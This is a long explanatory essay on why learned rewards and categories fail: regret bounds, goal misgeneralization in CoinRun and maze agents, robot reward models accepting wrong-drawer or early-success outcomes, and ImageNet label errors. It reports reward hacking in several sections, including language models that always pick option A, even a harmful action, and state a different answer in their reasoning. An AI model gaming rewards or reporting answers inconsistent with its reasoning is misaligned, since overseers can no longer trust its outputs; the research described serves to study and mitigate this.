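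Suppose a learned reward for stacking has an average error of 0.001. If one test image in a thousand shows a brick leaning against the gripper, the reward could be wrong by a full point on those images and exactly right on all the others. A policy that always leans the brick against the gripper would then get a perfect score without ever stacking it. Lee and colleagues found a mistake of this kind when they tested reward models for robots. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged.

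Average error does limit regret if the test data cover every situation well enough. If a situation makes up a share d of the data, its error can't exceed ε/d, where ε is the average error. If every situation had a share of at least 2%, an average error of 0.001 would mean an error of at most 0.05 anywhere. Assuming one reward per attempt, the learned reward could then underrate the best policy by at most 0.05 and overrate the trained one by at most 0.05, so regret couldn't exceed 0.1 if training found the policy with the highest learned reward. But no more than fifty situations can each have a 2% share, and a robot's camera can produce far more images than that.

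The other way to limit regret is to restrict the policy. If no situation is more than ten times as common under a policy as in the data, the policy's expected error is at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. Training then produces a policy at most 0.02 worse than the best one that obeys the same restriction.

Without a restriction, more optimization can make results worse even with the same reward model. One simple method generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the chosen answer has a higher learned reward than a random one n/(n+1) of the time, or 99% of the time when n is 99. But its regret can grow roughly in proportion to √n, so going from 4 answers to 100 could make it five times larger.

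Accuracy isn't enough for fast learning either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives the outputs nearly equal scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that overrating a mediocre output can also cause delay, because training may spend a long time on that output before it reaches the best one. A test that gives full reward for loose stacks might delay learning in this way, even if the robot eventually learned to stack firmly.

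*Correlated Proxies* (2024) turns the idea of restricting the policy into a training method. The method starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and penalizes the new policy for visiting states and taking actions at different rates from the reference policy. The paper proves that this can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In experiments on several tasks known for reward hacking, the method earned more true reward than the usual penalty, which compares only the actions the two policies choose in each state. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against the worst reward consistent with the same correlation. Both methods need a reasonable policy to start from, and Popov and colleagues had none for the Lego task until they had written a reward that worked.

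## The coin: when the reward is right and the learned category is wrong

In a video game, the software records exactly when the player touches a coin. A reward for collecting coins therefore needs no camera or human judge and has no borderline cases. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with such a reward in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

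In their game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

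It often touched the coin anyway, because the coin was in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, ran a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

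Langosco and colleagues compared how often their agent missed the coin with how often it would have missed an invisible one. It missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

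"Go to the end of the level" can mean more than one thing. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Their training algorithm also used a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. So the policy had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", although both were trained with rewards for touching a coin.

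An agent that ran into the nearest monster whenever the coin moved would also score badly, but only because it had lost its skill. To separate this from goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path averaged over agents that pursue various possible rewards. The right side is its probability averaged over "devices", which are rules for acting that have no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the inequality holds on average and the agent's reward is low. In a small grid world, a path straight to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable for an agent than for a device, while a randomly wandering path was more probable for a device. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify what counts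 as low reward. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could learn the task there with a little extra training.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In CoinRun the agent confused an object with a place. For a sharper test of categories, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line that appeared anywhere in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. It seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

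Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this description was too simple. They trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze with pure colors. A computer image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright only in the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one alone. A red line on a black background doesn't appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will go to the yellow gem because the gem is the only object it can detect.

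When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. A preference for shape and the green grid explain this equally well. Given a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split about evenly. Their training differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial settings and the levels it sees.

This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and testing a few agents would probably have missed it.

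A newer maze study, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found that shape usually mattered more than color. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as red crosses and blue rings, then gave them choices between 276 pairs of objects. Crosses had the strongest influence on what the agents pursued later, and the color black had the weakest. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different objects and networks, but they suggest there is no general answer to whether agents learn color or shape.

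The preferences were still fairly predictable. Brown and Young fitted a simple model of how training changes the value an agent places on each color and shape. Excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of pairs. However, they trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much its preferences depended on the random seed.

### Keys without chests

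The unintended goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

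Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that nobody had designed to show one. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it often had a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalized repeatedly. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, most published examples were deliberately constructed, and they don't show how common the failure is.

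### Why the reward can't decide

Suppose one team wants an agent to touch the coin, and another wants it to reach the spot where the coin always lies. Each team writes a correct reward for its own goal. In the original CoinRun levels, the two rewards are equal at every step. If both teams use the same algorithm and random seed, they will get identical networks. When somebody moves the coin, at least one team will find that its agent has the wrong goal. The reward can't have determined which team that is, just as past observations of emeralds can't determine whether emeralds are green or grue.

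Shah and colleagues give a numerical example in which an assistant learns Alice's preferences from the flights she has booked. Alice scores a flight by subtracting its cost, 5 points for each stop, and 3 points if it flies at night. The assistant has wrongly learned to add the cost, subtract 5 points for each stop, and add 2 points if it flies at night. The table shows one of Alice's past choices and a new one that illustrates the problem.

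| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Past | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New | Non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New | Non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both formulas select the flight Alice booked, because it was the only nonstop one. In the new choice, the assistant books the expensive night flight. More records of the past choice wouldn't show which formula is right. Designers need examples in which the two formulas disagree, a learner that already favors the right formula, or a way for the assistant to ask.

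### Moving the coin during training

Varying the coin's position during training can make the agent much more reliable at reaching it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more variation reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin randomly within the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent went to the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

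Other games needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. The original 100,000 CoinRun levels also varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few training levels with the coin away from the end may not be enough to teach an agent to pursue the coin. Suppose the return in each level is between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in one training level in 1,000. An agent that always goes to the end loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others. Its average return is therefore within 0.001 of the best possible, and training that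 stops that close to the optimum may produce this agent.

They propose minimizing the agent's worst-case regret instead, meaning its largest shortfall from the best possible return in any level. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the regret is high and makes the agent train on them. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps choosing levels with a moved coin. The ideal agent has no regret in any level, so an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.001 of the ideal has a regret of at most 0.001 in every level, however rare that level was in training. (This assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.)

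Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried succeeded at 1%. The best method, whose adversary also edited levels, did well in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

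The researchers gave that method the best possible return for each level, which real designers seldom know. Without that figure, the adversary had to use the agent's best past result as an estimate. In the maze with keys and chests, the method then did worse than ordinary training, because the agent rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce.

The method also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels. CoinRun can score a coin anywhere on the screen. If the reward depended on a dog's health, the membership test would be most likely to fail in unusual cases, so an adversary might train the agent on the test's mistakes.

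### Where the learner starts

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that had to learn a rule from data in which each word always played the same role, so they could learn either the rule or each word's role. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Models with a larger vocabulary passed, even though words and roles had matched just as perfectly in their training data. Perhaps the rule was easier to learn than the roles of so many words. "Move right" doesn't get harder to learn as the number of levels grows, which may be why 100,000 levels didn't help in CoinRun.

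What a language model has already learned also affects how it generalizes from new training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that training saved versions of a model on the same insecure code made some more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly safer. Designers can try to use this effect by first training a model on documents that describe the behavior they want. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) warns that such documents can also link two behaviors, so that later training on one brings out the other.

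### Asking which reward was meant

Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI that could let a person choose between possible rewards. After normal training, their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward there. The algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person looked at an image typical of each candidate and chose the coin, an agent trained on that reward got the coin in 71.70%.

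The comparison with the standard agent's 59.13% isn't entirely fair, because the new agent had also trained on levels with moved coins. A single answer was enough only because the algorithm had narrowed the possibilities to two and one of them was right. Eight candidates would take three yes-or-no answers, and no answer would help if the coin weren't among them. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could ask people whenever the goals that fit its training conflict, but it might defer too often to be useful, like a cautious selective classifier.

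People can't answer questions about everything they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a system could infer many of a person's values from those it already knows. For example, most people would guess that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because they assume the stranger wants to stay healthy. This approach seems promising for the flight assistant, which could have known that few people like paying more, but it would help less with an agent that has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

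### Always option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a version of CoinRun for language models. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The rewards were all accurate, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by choosing A. On new problems with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Larger models from the Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems.

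Some models worked out the right answer and still chose A. Another language model, used as a judge, found this mismatch in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number in the model's reasoning, gave a mismatch rate of only 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. When the model had trained with shuffled options, the rate on the simpler check was close to zero.

The habit also spread beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between a harmful action and honest work. The model chose the harmful action 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. They repeated a single question many times, but swapping the options shows that the model was responding to position rather than content.

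Further training with shuffled options corrected some models, but two of the three trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions. Brown and Young likewise found that an agent trained on a second goal still valued what it had valued in its first.

### Reaching for the old place

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and written instructions. Many learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards, but demonstrations can also be consistent with more than one goal. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with success rates above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks fell to 0% when researchers changed the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings. The models still made grasping movements when an irrelevant object replaced the target. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a model told to pick up tomato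 sauce reached for the butter, as it had in training. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) found that models would pick up almost any object put in front of them, regardless of which object the instruction named. More demonstrations help only if they add the relevant kind of variation, according to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026).

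Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six such models by swapping the requested object with another one and recording where the robot's gripper first closed. Five models almost always went to the place where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in 42 of 200 attempts, or 29 on a stricter count that left out possible coincidences.

This model did locate the object. The part of the network that processed the object's name focused on its new position in the image, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction affects the arm by two routes, one through image processing and one direct. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route through the image, the number of successful reaches fell from 29 to 0. When they blocked the direct route, it rose to 64. With the object in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost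 no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image route's effect and removed the direct route's effect while the robot was running, without retraining the model. On a larger set of tasks with moved objects, the arm reached the right object 52.6% of the time, up from 22.0%, and completed the task 40.8% of the time, up from 16.6%.

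## Labelled photographs: categories learned from human judgement

CoinRun's software records exactly when the character touches the coin, but people have to label what a photograph shows, and a classifier trained on their labels can learn their mistakes and habits too. The best-studied collection of labels is ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has been a standard test of image recognition for over a decade. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of each category, then asked people whether the category appeared in them. Each picture received one label, usually the search term used to find it.

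Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, re-examined the 50,000 ImageNet pictures used for testing. They collected suggested labels from several classifiers and kept the original label wherever all the classifiers agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five human raters judged each suggested label, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers combined the answers using an estimate of each rater's reliability.

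About 29% of the relabelled pictures contained several objects or fitted two labels with the same meaning, such as ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Another 3,163 pictures received no label. Among the rest, the original label was acceptable for 90%.

Classifiers had also learned how ImageNet's makers chose their labels. A picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and ImageNet has categories for all of them. Picking one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's choice for about 30% of the pictures labelled "desktop computer". Two of the best classifiers matched it for 71%, probably by using clues to which term the makers had searched for.

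Beyer and colleagues then trained networks that could give a picture several labels at once, and removed about 10% of the training pictures because their labels looked wrong. In the longest training runs, this raised one network's accuracy on the new labels from 81.6% to 84.1%.

### Mistakes and borderline cases

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. A classifier flagged items whose labels seemed improbable. Five workers then looked at each flagged item, or at each of a sample of flagged items in the largest datasets, and chose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone.

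At least 3.3% of labels were errors on average, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. ImageNet had 2,916 errors among its 50,000 test pictures, or 5.8%:

| What most workers chose | Pictures | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's suggestion | 1,428 | 49% |
| Both labels | 597 | 20% |
| Neither label | 293 | 10% |
| No majority | 598 | 21% |

The 1,428 pictures in the first row have obvious labelling mistakes that anyone can correct. In the second row, the original label was true, but so was at least one other. Borderline cases should mostly be in the last row, along with pictures that the workers couldn't identify. The method misses any borderline case in which the classifier predicts the same label as the original.

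Disagreement was much more common in a set of film reviews that had to be labelled either positive or negative. Of the 725 errors, 552 had no majority, perhaps because many reviews contain both praise and complaints.

Correcting the labels didn't change the classifiers' overall ranking. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong label and less likely to give the right one. A learner with more capacity can fit the labelling process more closely, including its errors.

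*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the newest relabelling. Seven trained annotators checked the test pictures with help from AI models and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of all the pictures needed more than one label.

For some of these errors, the correct label was hard to find. ImageNet labelled one snake a Saharan horned viper, but it was a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Questions such as "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?" needed a decision instead of more information. The team created an extra tag for toys, drawings and other imitations, and another for reflections in mirrors.

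Volkov and colleagues had already studied ImageNet's problems, so they expected to write reliable guidelines before they started. Instead, they had to revise the guidelines and category definitions repeatedly as new cases came up. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so they changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. The organizers in the foreign paraglider's case also had to refine a category after meeting something it didn't cover.

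### Labels as proportions

Designers can record how many people chose each label for a picture, instead of giving it a single label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture, from 2,571 people. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the pictures.

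They trained eight types of network on these proportions, called soft labels, and compared them with networks trained on single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.5% to 84.5%. On pictures of related but different things, such as a zebra that should count as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks' confidence improved more than their accuracy, since they gave their wrong answers much lower probabilities.

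Soft labels seem to give degree theorists the source they lacked for their numbers. If 30 out of 51 people call something a cat, its degree of cathood could be 0.59. However, with only 51 people, that figure has a standard error of about 0.07. It also combines different causes of disagreement. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people disagree. Nearly every animal that 59% of people call a cat is definitely a cat or definitely something else, and a sharper photograph would show which.

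If 59% of people called vessel 20 on the shelf a cup, a sharper photograph wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A robot should move closer to the animal but ask someone whether the vessel will do. A reward of 0.59 for each doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### What one click picks out

Segmentation systems mark which pixels belong to an object, so they have to settle where the object ends, a question that sorting whole pictures avoids. Suppose a user clicks on a shirt button in a photograph. The clicked pixel belongs to the button, the shirt and the person wearing it, and the user could mean any of them. A system that can give only one output has to guess or produce a compromise that matches none of the three.

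Meta's Segment Anything Model, or SAM, deals with this by producing several outlines. In Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, the system predicts three outlines for each object, with a confidence score for each, and shows the most confident one. The user can correct it with more clicks. The usual measure of success is the area that the predicted and intended outlines share, divided by the total area that they cover together. Across 37 datasets, the average was:

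| System | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 1 | 58.5% | 77.0% | 82.1% |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| SAM 3 | 66.1% | 81.3% | 85.1% |

SAM 3 is slightly better than SAM 2.1 after three or five clicks but no better after one. This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty with a single click is ambiguity about what the user meant. Wentworth's flower code relies on the user's outline to resolve the same ambiguity, since a petal is an object too.

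SAM 3 also accepts short phrases such as "striped cat" and marks everything in the picture that fits. These phrases can be ambiguous. "Mouse" could be an animal or a device, people differ about what counts as "large", and it is unclear whether a "mirror" includes its frame. A robot rewarded for the area of mirror it polishes would get more reward for polishing the whole object if the frame counted.

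Carion and colleagues asked three annotators to mark everything each phrase described in one set of pictures, and gave SAM 3 credit for matching any one annotator. The overall score combines how reliably the thing is detected as present or absent with how well each example is found and outlined. People scored 72.8 out of 100 and SAM 3 scored 54.1. For presence alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, people scored 0.94 and SAM 3 scored 0.82. So people nearly always agreed about whether something was in the picture, and their lower overall score came mostly from differences over which examples to mark and where their edges were.

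When Carion and colleagues marked objects the system had missed or wrongly included, three of these examples raised its score by 21.6 points over a phrase alone. The gains levelled off after four examples.

The researchers also trained the system on near misses, which are phrases for things that weren't in a picture but that the system might easily detect by mistake. With 30 such phrases per picture, the presence score rose from 0.44 to 0.68 in a shorter training run. Positive examples alone leave a category too wide, and random negative examples do little to narrow it.

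### Turning a picture into a reward

Designers can use an image model to reward a robot without collecting labels for each task. One method uses a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, which researchers have trained on captioned images. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. Training makes the vectors of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions, and pushes apart those of mismatched pairs. The score for a picture *u* and a phrase *v* is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

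score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If a robot is told to open the middle drawer, the designers can compare the last camera image with the phrase "open the middle drawer". Suppose the phrase has the vector (0.8, 0.6). An image of the middle drawer open, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96, and an image of closed drawers, at (0, 1), scores 0.6. An image of the upper drawer open might be at (0.5, 0.87) and score 0.92, almost as high as the correct drawer. Training with captions has probably done little to teach the networks to separate the two drawers, because it rarely contrasts a caption about one drawer with an otherwise identical picture of another.

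Newer reward models take several frames of video and output a probability of success or a mark out of five, but they can still mistake one drawer for another. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. The robot's success rate rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained the same robot on the simulator's record of task completion, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

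Two common checks would have missed the problem. Success improved during training, and the reward model, Robometer, scored the success above the failure in 85% of randomly chosen pairs. But most of those failures were obvious, with the robot achieving little. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, it scored the success higher in only 54% of pairs, barely better than guessing. At the cut-off its makers recommend, Robometer accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes in another set of attempts.

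The reward model doesn't need to prefer the wrong drawer for training to make the mistake more common. In the type of training that Luo and colleagues analyse, a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best policy under this penalty makes each outcome more or less frequent according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(r/β)

where *r* is the outcome's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes start at 17% and score 0.6, wrong-drawer failures start at 14% and score 0.55, and other failures start at 69% and score 0.1. With β at 0.5, the new frequencies are about 31%, 23% and 46%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow, because they both replace failures that score much lower.

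If a robot chooses directly between the right object and the wrong one, the outcome depends on which one scores higher. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a robot that had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. They tested three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training would make the robot stack the decoy more often in only one. In that arrangement, the rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two the robot stopped stacking it.

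For a repair, they used the simulator to redraw each attempt with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then looked like doing nothing. They also ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each row:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
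| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with redrawn images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The repair works well here, but it needs a simulator and someone to specify which drawer is the middle one, a distinction Robometer failed to make from the images.

Other recent studies found cruder failures. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to fit a nut into place, and the reward model often signalled success too early. Its rewards rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly fail in this way when used as rewards, because robots find behaviour that looks like progress. A model trained specifically to judge robots more often failed because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. General models can also underrate success. Lee and colleagues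 found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer.

*VLAW* (2026) found that its reward model labelled too many failures as successes when it simply answered yes or no. Accepting a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the number of false positives. This stricter cut-off wouldn't help much with the drawers, where the wrong outcome scores about as high as the right one.

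### Small changes that cross the boundary

Adversarial examples are pictures altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, often by changes too small for people to notice. The classifier may output "dog" with high confidence for a picture that still looks like a cat to a person. Even a small CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output.

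The classifier's boundary between cats and dogs therefore passes very close to ordinary photographs, in directions that people would never think to check. The classifier can still be highly accurate on test pictures, because neither the training nor the test pictures include changes in those directions. Good test results show that the learned category agrees with the human one on the photographs people take, which are a very small part of all possible images.

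Soft labels move the boundary a little. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) also reports two attacks that changed each colour value only slightly. Under the weaker attack, the eight networks averaged 21% accuracy when trained on single labels and about 25% when trained on proportions. Under the stronger attack, accuracy fell to 0% and 1% respectively, although the networks trained on proportions took more effort to fool.

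Reward training, like an attack, searches for inputs that score highly. A robot has less freedom than an attacker because it has to move real objects and can't set individual pixels, but moving objects is enough if an open upper drawer already earns a high score.

Some people who have discussed the diamond maximizer think research on adversarial examples could make learned categories safe to optimize. If someone alters a picture of a cat until an ordinary classifier outputs "dog", the result often still looks like a cat, but if the classifier was trained to resist small changes, the result tends to look like a dog. Supporters argue by analogy that an agent that maximized the output of a robust diamond classifier should end up making diamonds. They accept that the agent might, for example, make only stones with the typical cut shape and ignore the possibility of a planet of solid carbon, but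 they would still count this as a success because it would make a great many diamonds.

The argument is plausible for invisible changes to pixels, but it doesn't extend easily to a powerful agent. Researchers usually train and test robustness against changes below a fixed size, while an agent can look for objects unlike anything in the training data. This kind of robustness also wouldn't have helped with the drawers, because the reward model misjudged an ordinary, undistorted picture of the open upper drawer. Even a perfect classifier of diamond pictures would accept the SmartVault's faked footage. Supporters also suggest aiming for cases where the classifier is most certain, but a confident mistake such as the glass fake would still pass.

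### What machine vision still gets wrong

In November 2026, several groups published tests that compare models with people on visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) finds consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 questions that are easy for people, with tasks such as counting, reading text and following moving objects. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can see a whole that emerges from smaller parts. On one set of 60 pictures, two people averaged 67%, while GPT-5.5 scored 18% and the better of two other models scored 30%. The gap is large, although the human sample is very small and newer models than GPT-5.5 are available.

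On more ordinary pictures, different models tend to fail on different questions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly under one set of viewing conditions. Eleven strong models all got 261 of these right, and there were only two that nine or more of the models got wrong. Designers could therefore catch many mistakes by using several models as judges. People were an imperfect standard too, since only 75% to 86% of participants gave the most common answer to a typical question, depending on how they viewed the picture and question.

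One person's label can be wrong even when the question is easy and has a clear answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers removed every question that fewer than three of them got right, and kept 136 for the final exam. Individuals answered those correctly 90.8% of the time, typically taking about a minute per question. A reviewer attributed all their misses to human error rather than ambiguity in the questions.

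Even a small error rate matters when a model supplies the rewards. Each of Luo and colleagues' main training runs used 5,040 robot attempts, so a model that misjudged 2% of them would give about 100 wrong rewards. If these mistakes were random, they would mostly slow the robot's learning, but if the model made them whenever the robot's arm half hid a drawer, the robot could learn to keep its arm there.

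## The pedestrian with a bicycle: a crash and the labels behind it

Some systems use labels to predict where things will go, so a wrong label can make them expect an object in the wrong place a few seconds later. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Federal accident investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

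### Four labels

The car's sensors included cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When they detected an object, the software tracked it and labeled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The software then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

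Uber's engineers had made several choices that caused the software's predictions to depend heavily on an object's label. When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The software gave no goal to an object labeled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was about 115 metres from the nearest one. The software could still predict from a pedestrian's measured speed that she would cross, but only if it kept labeling her a pedestrian.

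It never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian at all. All the labels below except the first came from lidar:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
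| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, gives the first label as "other" in one passage but as "vehicle" in its timeline.

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres from the median and the car was 107 metres away in the right-hand lane. Judging by the width of the lanes, she walked about 9 metres before the car hit her, at an average of 1.6 metres per second. Two positions recorded half a second apart would have shown her 80 centimetres closer to the car's lane. But the label kept changing, and each new label restarted the record of her positions.

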